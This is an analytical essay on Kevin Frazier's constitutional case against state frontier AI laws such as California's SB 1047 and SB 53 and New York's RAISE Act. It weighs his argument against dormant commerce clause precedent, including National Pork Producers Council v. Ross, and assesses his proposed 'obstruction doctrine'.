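# Kevin Frazier's case against state frontier AI laws and for federal preemption

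## Kevin Frazier, the three state bills and the constitutional rules in dispute

Kevin Frazier is an American legal scholar who argues that US states lack the authority to regulate how companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. He thinks one state's rule on how such a model is trained binds the whole country, so Congress should make these rules instead. He wants Congress to preempt existing state laws, or at least pause them.

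Frazier runs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas's law school and is a senior editor at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Texas Law's *Kevin Frazier* also lists earlier jobs at Google and Cloudflare, a clerkship with the chief justice of the Montana Supreme Court, a post teaching constitutional law at St. Thomas University and a research fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI. He is a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute and an adjunct research fellow at the Cato Institute, according to the Civitas Institute's *Kevin Frazier*. Both organizations generally favor light regulation. His frequent co-author Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

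Frazier has written about state power over AI since at least mid-2025. His essay *Preempting Fragmentation*, which the National Law Review's *Kevin Frazier* dates to June 30, 2025, argued that federalism itself calls for a single national path for AI development. That September he testified before a House Judiciary subcommittee at a hearing on "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" He does not object to checking models before release, and he and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, have proposed a voluntary way to do it.

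### What the three bills required

Frazier objects to state development rules, which are legal duties governing how a company trains, tests or releases a model. Use rules govern how someone uses an AI system in a particular setting, such as hiring or medicine. Two California bills and one New York bill are the main attempts at development rules for frontier models.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) went furthest. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against intruders, build in a way to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol with tests for "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer could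 not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Pillsbury (2024), a law firm, put the maximum penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, those penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

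Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He rejected the idea that California had no role where national security was at stake. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Opponents of state frontier laws can cite his doubts about thresholds, but he did not argue that the bill exceeded the state's constitutional power.

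Exactly a year later Newsom signed a much smaller successor, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must be of a kind listed in the bill, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

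The company must also summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models that it uses only internally. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

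SB 53 is a mild development rule. It does not prescribe a training method or a safety test. Each company decides what to promise, but can be fined for breaking its published promises. Newsom openly hoped the law would have influence elsewhere. In his signing statement, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes, he spoke of California's part in shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", a phrase Frazier's side could cite in support of its case.

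New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was narrowed twice on its way into law. An early Senate version required large developers to commission an independent audit every year and publish the auditor's report. It also protected whistleblowers and required companies to write a safety protocol before training their first model large enough to be covered. Lawmakers removed all these provisions before voting. Plural's *S 6953* dates the shortened version to June 9, 2025, and its passage by both chambers to June 12.

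The bill that reached Governor Kathy Hochul therefore had no audit duty, but it was still much tougher than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models to install "appropriate safeguards" and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also barred them from releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047's percentages would produce for a model at the minimum cost that bill covered.

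Hochul signed that bill on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to change it, and signed the changes on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). In her memorandum at the first signing, she criticized the bill for imposing broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) suspected that she had another motive, which was that California's model looked less likely to provoke the industry.

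The final text, from the New York State Senate (2026), replaces the entire 2025 version and copies long passages of SB 53. It drops the ban on risky releases and the general duty to install safeguards, and it narrows the definition of a reportable incident. The 2025 text required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make the model work) if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, theft is a reportable incident in its own right only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

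New York still requires more than California in a few respects. It kept the 72-hour deadline. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement that identifies its main owners, and it must pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, can write rules and add reporting requirements. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so it covers a company that trains its model in Texas and offers it to New Yorkers.

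| Measure and outcome | Developers covered | Ban on risky release | Yearly outside audit | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Models over 10²⁶ operations and $100m in training cost | Yes | Yes, from 2026 | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Models over 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500m revenue | No | No | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1m per violation |
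| RAISE, early 2025 print, replaced June 2025 | Over $100m spent on training compute | Yes | Yes | 72 hours | $10m, then $30m |
| RAISE as passed June 2025, later replaced | Over $100m spent on training compute | Yes | No | 72 hours | $10m, then $30m |
| RAISE as amended, in force from January 2027 | Models over 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500m revenue | No | No | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1m, then $3m |

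The narrowing matters to Frazier's case because he relies on the danger of a patchwork, a term he and others use for many differing state AI laws in force at once. Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded in February 2026 that there was not yet a patchwork, at least for frontier models, because New York had chosen to match California. That is a fair description of the two texts, but New York can add reporting requirements without another vote in the legislature, so the two states' rules could still diverge.

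### The constitutional rules

The commerce clause of the US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Congress could use it, for example, to set one national standard for housing pigs whose meat crosses state lines. If Congress made that standard exclusive, it would override a stricter California rule. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. States can preempt local law in the same way. SB 53 overrides any local ordinance adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, evidently because California's legislators did not want a patchwork of local rules.

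Congress can preempt state AI laws, but two attempts to bar state regulation of AI failed there in 2025. Frazier's constitutional argument is meant to apply even if Congress doesn't act. The usual basis for such a claim is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that courts infer from the commerce clause. It limits state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it. The Supreme Court's syllabus for *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) gives an old example. New York once barred out-of-state dairy farmers from selling milk in the state for less than the minimum price it guaranteed its own farmers. The Court struck down the law as a trade barrier protecting a local industry.

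Extraterritoriality is the reach of a state's law to conduct outside its borders, and lawyers dispute how far the Constitution limits it. Connecticut, for instance, required out-of-state beer merchants to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states, so a brewer planning a discount in Massachusetts had to consider Connecticut's law first. The Court struck this law down too, and for years challengers cited the case as proof that a state may not control commerce outside its borders.

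Under Pike balancing, named after a 1970 case, a court strikes down a law that looks neutral if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered growers to pack Arizona-grown cantaloupes in the state, even where they could do the work more efficiently elsewhere, and the Court struck down the order.

### *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*

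In 2023 the Supreme Court reconsidered both extraterritoriality and Pike in a case about pork, and anyone who wants a court to strike down SB 53 or the RAISE Act has to contend with that decision. California's Proposition 12 forbids the sale in the state of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, or from those pigs' immediate offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost falls on farmers elsewhere. Two trade groups, the National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation, sued, but conceded that the law treats Californian farmers no better than others. The lower courts dismissed the suit before any trial, and on May 11 the Supreme Court affirmed by five votes to four.

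The producers mainly argued that the dormant commerce clause contains an "almost per se" (nearly automatic) rule against state laws whose practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. They drew this rule from the milk and beer cases and a similar one about liquor. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, answered that each of those laws had discriminated against outsiders, and that the broad language about out-of-state effects had to be read in that context. He reasoned that nearly every state law affects people beyond the state's border, so the producers' rule would have endangered many laws that everyone accepts as valid. NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) points out that all nine justices rejected the rule, including the four who dissented in part. This is the most awkward part of the decision for Frazier,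 because the fact that a Californian rule changes what a company does in Texas or Washington no longer comes close to proving a violation on its own.

The Court's split on Pike balancing was more complicated. Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought that no court could weigh the producers' costs against Californians' moral and health interests, because the two have no common measure. Gorsuch, Thomas, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan held that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, which a challenger must do before a court does any balancing. Barrett found the alleged burden substantial, as did Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Samuel Alito, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. According to the Federalist Society, Roberts would have sent the case back for the lower court to apply Pike.

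Five justices, then, thought that costs of this kind could amount to a substantial burden, and six were willing to let courts weigh economic burdens against noneconomic benefits. The producers lost because only Roberts's group of four held both views. The decision narrowed the doctrine, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) says, but it left the Pike test in place.

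A court would weigh an AI company's Pike claim somewhat differently. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act mostly require companies to publish and report, which looks cheap compared with rebuilding barns, so a substantial burden might be harder to show. But Barrett's objection would have less force, because avoided deaths and property damage are easier to compare with compliance costs than the welfare of pigs is, even if nobody can say with much confidence how many deaths a published framework prevents.

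Gorsuch wrote that courts must sometimes decide "where one State's authority ends and another's begins", and that the Court was refusing only to settle every such question with a nearly automatic rule. In a separate opinion that no other justice joined, Kavanaugh wrote that laws like Proposition 12 may also raise questions under the Import-Export Clause, which restricts state taxes on imports and exports; the Privileges and Immunities Clause, which protects citizens of one state from discrimination by another; and the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which requires states to respect one another's laws and judgments.

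## The argument that one state's rules for AI training bind the whole country

Gorsuch left open where one state's authority ends and another's begins. Frazier argues that a state's authority ends at its border, and that a state rule on how to train a frontier model reaches beyond it. He made this argument in August 2025 in *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, published in The Regulatory Review, and repeated it to a House subcommittee the next month in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025).

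### The steps of the argument

Frazier starts with the Articles of Confederation, which loosely united the states before the Constitution. Under them, New York charged fees to ships passing through its waters, and some states refused to honor other states' court judgments. In his account, the founders responded by giving Congress authority over the matters on which the country's economic and political stability depends. Frazier counts frontier AI among these, partly because AI has made it easier to create biological weapons. He concludes that regulating frontier models belongs "squarely and exclusively" to the national government.

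The dispute is over whether Congress's power to regulate AI is exclusive, since hardly anyone doubts that it has the power. Frazier's historical examples include currency and diplomacy, but the Constitution expressly forbids states to coin money or make treaties. It has no such clause about dangerous products, so Frazier needs another reason why states may not regulate AI too.

Frazier bases the limit on a state's power beyond its borders on the equality of the states. At the founding, Virginia had about a fifth of the country's population but no more authority over national affairs than Delaware. He argues that California's huge economy likewise gives it no right to govern people elsewhere. The cases he cites for this limit include *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig*, the New York milk case, which Gorsuch read in 2023 as a case about discrimination. In The Regulatory Review, Frazier traces the limit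 to the dormant commerce clause and the three clauses that Kavanaugh listed. He concedes that there is "little consensus on the precise source", but insists that an unclear rule can still be enforceable.

Frazier's argument is specific to AI because it rests on how frontier models are trained. A developer trains a model over several months, using vast amounts of data and computing power, and offers the result everywhere. Training is "not a modular process", Frazier writes. A lab cannot train one model for New York and another for Texas, let alone afford 50 training runs. If New York makes a lab change its training, Texans get the changed model too.

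Texans never voted for New York's legislators. Frazier thinks this breaks the link between government and consent, and leaves Americans "under the thumbs of state legislators" they cannot remove. Precedent gives his argument some support. In a later paper, *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026), Frazier cites Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's explanation that courts often defer to state safety rules because the burden usually falls on local businesses, which can fight a bad rule in their own legislature.

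O'Connor's reasoning helps Frazier less against California than against New York. Frazier and Thierer (2025) point out in *1,000 AI Bills* that many of the leading models come from California. Their developers can lobby in Sacramento, where SB 1047's opponents won. New York has less of the industry, so its legislators have less reason to worry about the costs. Still, out-of-state pig farmers lost their case against California even though they had no vote there.

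Finally, Frazier argues that congressional silence gives the states no extra power. Congress may choose not to regulate a subject, and he says a state that steps in anyway has a "state savior complex". His main example is Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, who said the bill would "keep everyone in the city, state, country, and world safe" from extreme risks. Frazier thinks legislators who make such claims are "tacitly admitting" that they mean to regulate beyond their borders.

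That reads too much into remarks meant to promote a bill. A legislator can hope that a law will help the whole world without claiming authority over it, and New Yorkers are among the people Bores wanted to protect. SB 1047 defined critical infrastructure by the effect its loss would have on security, health or safety within California. But talk of helping the whole world could hurt a state in court, because courts applying Pike balancing weigh a law's burdens against its *local* benefits, so deaths avoided in Ohio might not count in New York's favor.

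### What one developer must do under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The argument depends on the factual claim that state laws make developers train their models differently. OpenAI is a convenient test case because it and Elon Musk's xAI were the two developers that met both states' thresholds for the main duties, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules through June 2026. The table lists what the two laws require of such a company once the RAISE Act takes effect in January.

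| Duty under one or both laws | What OpenAI must supply | Would it need a different model? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | A document, and the processes it promises | Only if its own framework calls for one |
| Summarize risk assessments at release, and report on models used only internally | Reports | No |
| Disclose whether outside evaluators took part | A statement in a report | No |
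| Report critical incidents: within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or 24 hours in both if danger is imminent | A reporting process | No |
| Protect whistleblowers (California) | Internal procedures and notices to staff | No |
| File an ownership statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs (New York) | A form and a fee | No |

Only the first duty could affect the model itself. Suppose OpenAI promises in its framework to train each model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. If OpenAI skipped that training, either state could seek a fine. But OpenAI would have chosen to make that promise, and it could use one framework for both states.

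Soon after Newsom signed SB 53, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Frazier on the *Scaling Laws* podcast that "it's not mandating what they have to do", only that companies be open about it (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener 2025). He suggested that a company with no safety policy could comply by saying so. The statute is stricter, because it requires large developers to have a framework, but his description shows how little he meant to dictate.

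In July 2026, Frazier described the RAISE Act's duties as publishing safety protocols, submitting to an oversight office and reporting incidents within 72 hours. None of these duties governs training, but he still wrote that a developer "cannot simultaneously train models that comply with" New York's mandates, California's expectations and whatever other states add. His source is the House hearing of September 2025, which took place before either state's governor had signed its law.

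The claim was easier to defend at the time of that hearing. The version of the RAISE Act then awaiting Hochul's decision still required safeguards and banned risky releases, and either rule could have forced a developer to change a model. In an early 2026 article on the R Street Institute's website, Frazier and Thierer concede that some AI rules may leave the model itself unchanged. They say the line between those rules and ones that change the model is hard to draw, but it is fairly easy to draw for the two enacted laws.

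### SB 1047 and its reach

California's SB 1047 fits Frazier's description much better, though many of its duties would not have required changes to the model itself. Developers would have had to protect the model from intruders, undergo compliance audits, and be able to stop training and shut down every copy under their control. The duties that could have required changes to the model were the ban on risky releases and the duty to take reasonable care to prevent such risks.

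If tests had shown a new model giving dangerous help with a chemical weapon, the developer would have had to retrain it, add safeguards or keep it off the market. The legislature's summary of the ban refers to "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use", without limiting it to use in California. People in every state could have ended up with an altered model or no model at all. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

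Even so, not every change to a model requires repeating months of training. SB 1047 distinguishes initial training from fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model with additional data, and from later changes such as connecting it to other software. A company can also put filters around a model or block users in particular places. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that online platforms can now tailor their products to each state's law, and that this has begun to change how courts judge burdens on interstate commerce. Frazier and Thierer reply, in the R Street Institute article, that models are sensitive, so a small change in training can alter their answers in lasting ways, like swapping sugar for salt in a cookie recipe. This is a good reason to avoid maintaining many differently trained models, but a less persuasive objection to a filter that operates only in one state.

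Frazier has given two accounts of whom SB 1047 would have covered. In May 2025, about seven months after the veto, Frazier and Thierer wrote that the bill would have regulated frontier systems "developed in California". In 2026, Frazier wrote that its main requirements would have applied to "any company doing business in the state", wherever it developed its systems.

The bill's definition of a developer contains neither limit. It covers anyone who does the initial training of a large enough model, or spends enough on fine-tuning one, and does not mention California. The earlier account is therefore too narrow. The later one is closer, because in practice a state can enforce its law only against companies with some connection to it, but "any company" leaves out the bill's size thresholds.

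Frazier's objection is much stronger if California can punish a Texas company over a model trained in Texas than if the law covers only models developed in California. A state has obvious authority over work done on its own territory, so the narrower law would be hard to call extraterritorial, no matter how many people elsewhere used the models. California courts generally presume that a state statute doesn't apply outside the state unless the legislature indicates otherwise, and a judge might have used that presumption to narrow the bill.

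### Pigs, models and the Supreme Court

Any version of the argument has to distinguish AI training rules from Proposition 12, the California law at issue in *Pork Producers*. Frazier told the subcommittee that "a pig is a pig", whereas a model trained to meet one state's requirements will differ from one trained to meet another's. Proposition 12 changed how farmers housed their pigs but, on his account, did not change the product. *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, his reworking of the testimony for a Yale regulation blog, puts more weight on cost. Frazier argues there that farmers can feasibly build new pens, but training a second frontier model would be "a billion dollar undertaking". The R Street Institute article adds that a farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and the rest differently.

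That last point is his best, because the Court relied on it. Gorsuch observed that farmers could change all their pens, separate the pork bound for California or stop selling there. In *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo to an industry group called the American Innovators Network, the law firm Arnold & Porter advises that the most promising Pike claims against AI laws concern those that a company cannot escape by leaving the state's market or splitting its production. A challenger would also have a stronger case if companies could not pass their costs on to customers, or if the burdens fell more heavily on consumers in other states.

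A law that actually dictated how to train a model could meet several of these conditions. High compliance costs would also strengthen a challenge. The pork producers alleged costs of $290 million to $348 million across the industry, an increase of about 9 percent per pig, and Roberts and three other justices thought the allegations were strong enough for the case to continue. If a state forced a lab to pay for a second billion-dollar training run, the lab would have a serious claim.

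SB 53 and the final RAISE Act meet almost none of the conditions. A developer does not need to split its production, because it can release the same model everywhere and file different reports in California and New York. Companies this large can probably pass on the cost of those reports, and nothing suggests that customers in Ohio would pay more than customers in New York.

The contrast between pigs and models is weaker without the point about splitting production. Sellers normally obey the law of the place where they sell, even when it regulates the product itself, and Arnold & Porter consider states to be on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI developed, deployed or sold within their borders. Frazier answers that the seller of an ordinary product can make a separate version for a strict state. But he acknowledges in his testimony that California's emissions rules have also affected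 the rest of the country. He distinguishes AI mainly by its importance, as the greatest source of human flourishing yet. Congress could reasonably give weight to that, but it is hard to see how a judge could base a rule about state power on it.

Courts have left some room for an argument about territory. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down Minnesota's attempt to regulate the prices drug makers charged wholesalers outside the state, and said that a challenger to such a law need not show discrimination. The case concerned prices in sales made wholly outside Minnesota, so it helps Frazier only by analogy. The law firm Arnold & Porter imagines a North Dakota law that regulates AI development anywhere because the state wants AI to be safe, and thinks it could be vulnerable to challenge, especially if the out-of-state work had little effect in North Dakota. SB 1047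 resembled that law more than SB 53 does, though California could have answered that a catastrophe caused by AI would not be a minor effect.

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, rejects the commerce clause case against the leading state laws. Bullock (2025) called it "legally meritless" in November, in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, and "legally dubious" a month later, in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. Bullock was responding to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, not to Frazier. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, the firm argues that many state AI bills impose costs far beyond the state that outweigh their local benefits, and that startups cannot easily keep their products out of individual states.

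Bullock replies that state laws generally survive unless they discriminate against outsiders, and that whether the RAISE Act makes people safer is a question for legislators. The first claim needs qualifying, since *Pike* balancing survived *Pork Producers*. Bullock's stronger point is that the Court in *Pike* expressly distinguished Arizona's cantaloupe rule from safety legislation, where it had long accepted local regulation.

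Frazier's best response is *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), which he and Thierer cite in the R Street Institute article. Iowa banned 65-foot trucks from its roads in the name of safety, and the Court struck the ban down for its effect on a national transport network. A law can therefore be struck down even if its purpose is safety. But the Court found Iowa's safety benefit illusory, and *Pork Producers* treated state rules on trucks and trains as a distinct line of Pike cases. To use *Kassel* against SB 53, a company would have to show that publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents does almost no good and seriously burdens interstate commerce.

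### Whether the states' laws conflict

O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, knew of no clear case in which a company could not comply with two states' AI laws at once. Such a case should exist if no single model could satisfy several states. Colorado and Utah, for instance, required different disclosures, so a company needed a separate process for each, which is costly for a startup but possible. O'Donoghue wrote in June 2025, before either state frontier law was signed, but the OpenAI example shows that a company can comply with both of those laws too. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, and a company that meets the shorter one in both states complies with both laws.

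Frazier can fairly reply that a state law can be unconstitutional even if companies are able to comply with it. Trucking companies could have obeyed Iowa's law by using shorter trucks, and they still won their case. With this reply, Frazier can defend his legal argument against O'Donoghue's objection, but not his claim that one developer cannot train models to satisfy both New York and California.

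The states' frontier laws are also growing more alike. CSIS compared six state bills and found that all require developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York no longer include the shutdown requirement. The main exception is outside evaluation, which Illinois made compulsory in SB 315, signed in July 2026. A Michigan bill would do the same, while California and New York only ask companies to disclose whether they used it.

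Frazier and Thierer predicted something like this in May 2025, when the RAISE Act still included a yearly audit. They warned that labs would soon be seeking different auditors in different states to judge them by different standards. That could start to happen if Michigan follows Illinois. Using two auditors would add cost and perhaps delay, but a lab could show both of them the same model.

Frazier also objects to one state setting rules for the whole country, even if other states adopt similar laws. In the R Street Institute article, he and Thierer accept that the California and New York laws are "more moderate than their previous iterations", but insist that Albany and Sacramento "should not be dictating national standards". They cite Hochul's boast that the RAISE Act sets the national standard. When New York copies California, the complaint about a patchwork of state laws becomes weaker,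 but there is more reason to say that California is writing everyone's rules.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) did not think any state was about to set national policy for AI as a whole, and it considered universal preemption probably unnecessary for now. But it judged that the case for federal regulation is strongest in model development, because the industry is national and the federal government is building expertise in it. Frazier could cite that judgment in Congress, but it does not imply that California or New York has exceeded its constitutional power.

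## The obstruction doctrine and the first court cases on state AI laws

In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, which the Cato Institute published on July 28, 2026, Frazier writes that after *Pork Producers* it is unclear how far challengers can still use the dormant commerce clause against state laws, including AI laws, that constrain people elsewhere. He proposes a broader theory, under which a state law is unconstitutional if it closes off a national market, splits up a subject that needs one national rule, or hinders a sustained federal initiative. He argues that courts have applied these three tests for more than a century without giving them a common name.

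Under Frazier's obstruction doctrine, courts would first ask whether a state law undermines the conditions for a functioning union, such as free movement of goods and protection from regulations that people had no part in making. They would then look for discrimination or undue burdens, as they do under the dormant commerce clause. Courts could use the doctrine only to strike laws down. It would give Congress no new power, and Frazier accepts that the result may sometimes be no rule at all. If courts struck down the states' frontier laws before Congress passed its own, nothing equivalent would replace them.

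### The cases behind the three tests

Frazier bases each of the three tests on an objection the Supreme Court raised in *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Buck wanted to run buses between Seattle and Portland on a federally funded highway. Oregon approved, but Washington refused because it thought the two cities already had enough transport. Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the Court, held that the main purpose of Washington's law was to prohibit competition, not to protect the road or the people on it. He objected that Washington was deciding who could use the highway rather than how they used it, that only the federal government should judge whether interstate service was sufficient, and that the refusal defeated Congress's purpose in paying for interstate highways.

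Brandeis's distinction between who may use the highways and how they use them also helps the states. Washington could charge Buck fees and make him drive safely, but it could not keep him off the route because it thought there were already enough buses. Neither California nor New York claims the power to decide that the country has enough AI developers. New York requires large developers to file an ownership statement, but it does not choose which of them may operate.

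Frazier illustrates the market-access test with *Great A&P Tea Co. v. Cottrell* (1976). Mississippi refused to let A&P sell milk from its Louisiana plant because Louisiana had not agreed to accept Mississippi's milk in return. Officials had found nothing wrong with the milk or the dairy. The Supreme Court struck down the reciprocity requirement and rejected the argument that a trade barrier is harmless if states can remove it by mutual agreement. Frazier concludes that the Constitution guarantees access to other states' markets rather than leaving it to each state's discretion.

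He relies on *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945) for the uniformity test. Arizona penalized railroads for running trains with more than 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars, though freight trains elsewhere often had more than 125. Railroads had to break up long trains when they entered the state and reassemble them when they left. Congress had declined to regulate train length, but the Court held that any rule on it had to be national. Frazier infers that states should not treat congressional silence as an invitation to act, because the strictest state could then control the whole network. This is his most useful precedent, since Arizona defended its law as a safety measure and no federal law conflicted with it.

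Frazier relies mainly on *Kassel* to support the federal-initiatives test. In that case, the Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks. He points out that the justices named no federal statute or program that Iowa had obstructed. He thinks they inferred a federal interest from decades of spending on roads, and he would extend the same protection to the internet and the power grid. He pairs *Kassel* with *Raymond Motor Transportation v. Rice* (1978), in which Wisconsin's limit on truck length was so costly that some companies drove around the state.

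A passage Frazier quotes from *Kassel* weakens his case. According to the lead opinion, when Congress has not set uniform standards, "some burdens associated with state safety regulations must be tolerated." Iowa lost because its law had an illusory safety benefit and significantly harmed interstate transport. On that reasoning, courts could uphold a state safety law with real benefits where Congress has not set uniform standards.

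Frazier also thinks states can obstruct deliberate federal restraint. Under the uniformity test, he thinks Congress's silence may mean that a subject belongs to Congress alone. Challengers could therefore use Congress's inaction against a state under two of his three tests, and it is hard to see when inaction would count in the state's favor.

### How Frazier applies the tests to the RAISE Act and SB 1047

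Frazier argues that the RAISE Act fails the uniformity test because a developer cannot train models to satisfy every state that sets standards. But none of the duties he lists under the act governs how models are trained. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

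The comparison with *Southern Pacific* therefore fails for the RAISE Act as it now stands. A railroad had to change its train at Arizona's border, whereas a developer can offer New Yorkers the same model as everyone else and send the state a report. New York's law has some national effect, because a safety protocol published to comply with it is public in Texas too, but it doesn't force anyone in Texas to use a different model.

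Frazier objects to SB 1047's shutdown requirement, outside audits and risk assessments before release. He argues that these fail the market-access test because California would have conditioned access to its market on compliance with rules that Congress had not authorized.

Applied this way, the test would strike down far too many laws, since nearly every product standard sets conditions for selling in a market, including Proposition 12, which the Court upheld. In *Cottrell*, Mississippi excluded sound milk because Louisiana's government had not signed a reciprocity agreement, whereas SB 1047 would have kept a model off the market because of what its own developer had done or failed to do. Frazier would have a better argument under the uniformity test, because the bill's ban on risky releases could have forced a developer to change a model for the whole country.

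### Objections to the doctrine

*Buck* is itself a dormant commerce clause case, so giving its reasoning a new name may not protect it from *Pork Producers*. Frazier raises this objection himself and compares *Buck* with *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 decision that struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. No one could revive *Lochner* by relabeling it. But he replies that *Lochner* fell because the Court abandoned the whole doctrine behind it, whereas in *Pork Producers* it only questioned whether judges can weigh moral preferences against economic costs and left the principles of market access and national uniformity untouched. He adds that his doctrine draws on other parts of the Constitution, including the guarantee clause, which promises every state a republican form of government.

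He is right that the older cases remain good law, but a company could already cite *Southern Pacific* under the dormant commerce clause without a new doctrine. His reply also omits the Court's unanimous rejection of the producers' extraterritoriality rule in *Pork Producers*. That part of the decision matters most here, because Frazier attacks SB 1047 for its "predictable and substantive extraterritorial effect". The guarantee clause adds little to his case, since he acknowledges that the argument has appeared mostly in law reviews and seldom in court.

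A court might also confine the railroad and trucking cases to transport. In *Pork Producers*, Gorsuch noted that the few decisions striking down laws that treated everyone alike had often concerned trucks and trains, and he thought the pork producers' claim was far from that core. Frazier answers that roads and rails were examples of the commercial networks that the federal government has built, maintained or deliberately left open. That reasoning could plausibly extend the cases to the internet, and perhaps to data centers, but it fits a frontier model less well, because a model is a product that companies deliver over a network. The cases he cites on milk and waste did not involve trucks or trains, but they concerned laws that shut outsiders out of a local market.

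Frazier admits that each test rests on only a few cases and needs much more evidence. In a blog post on the day the paper came out, he wrote that "a handful of cases under a pithy title" does not justify remaking the law of federalism. His evidence supports that caution better than it supports the paper's conclusion, which presents the three tests as sufficient to settle the most pressing constitutional questions about state AI regulation.

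Frazier also acknowledges a case that went the other way, *Bradley v. Public Utilities Commission of Ohio* (1933), in which the Court let Ohio keep an interstate trucking company off a congested road. He calls the decision a misstep, partly because the state had studied only 2.5 miles of highway. But the result fits Brandeis's reasoning in *Buck* quite well, because Ohio was trying to prevent accidents rather than competition.

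The hardest problem is deciding which subjects are national. In *Cooley v. Board of Wardens* (1851), the Court held that some subjects of commerce need a uniform rule and others need rules that vary by place. It treated harbor pilots' fees as local, even though the ships they guided carried interstate and foreign trade. Frazier concedes that the boundary "is not fixed" and moves as the economy changes. He thinks the national side may now include local bans on data centers, and he would use the doctrine against a New York law that charges fossil fuel companies $75 billion for climate damage. If the boundary is that flexible, judges could end up deciding how much regulation a new industry should face.

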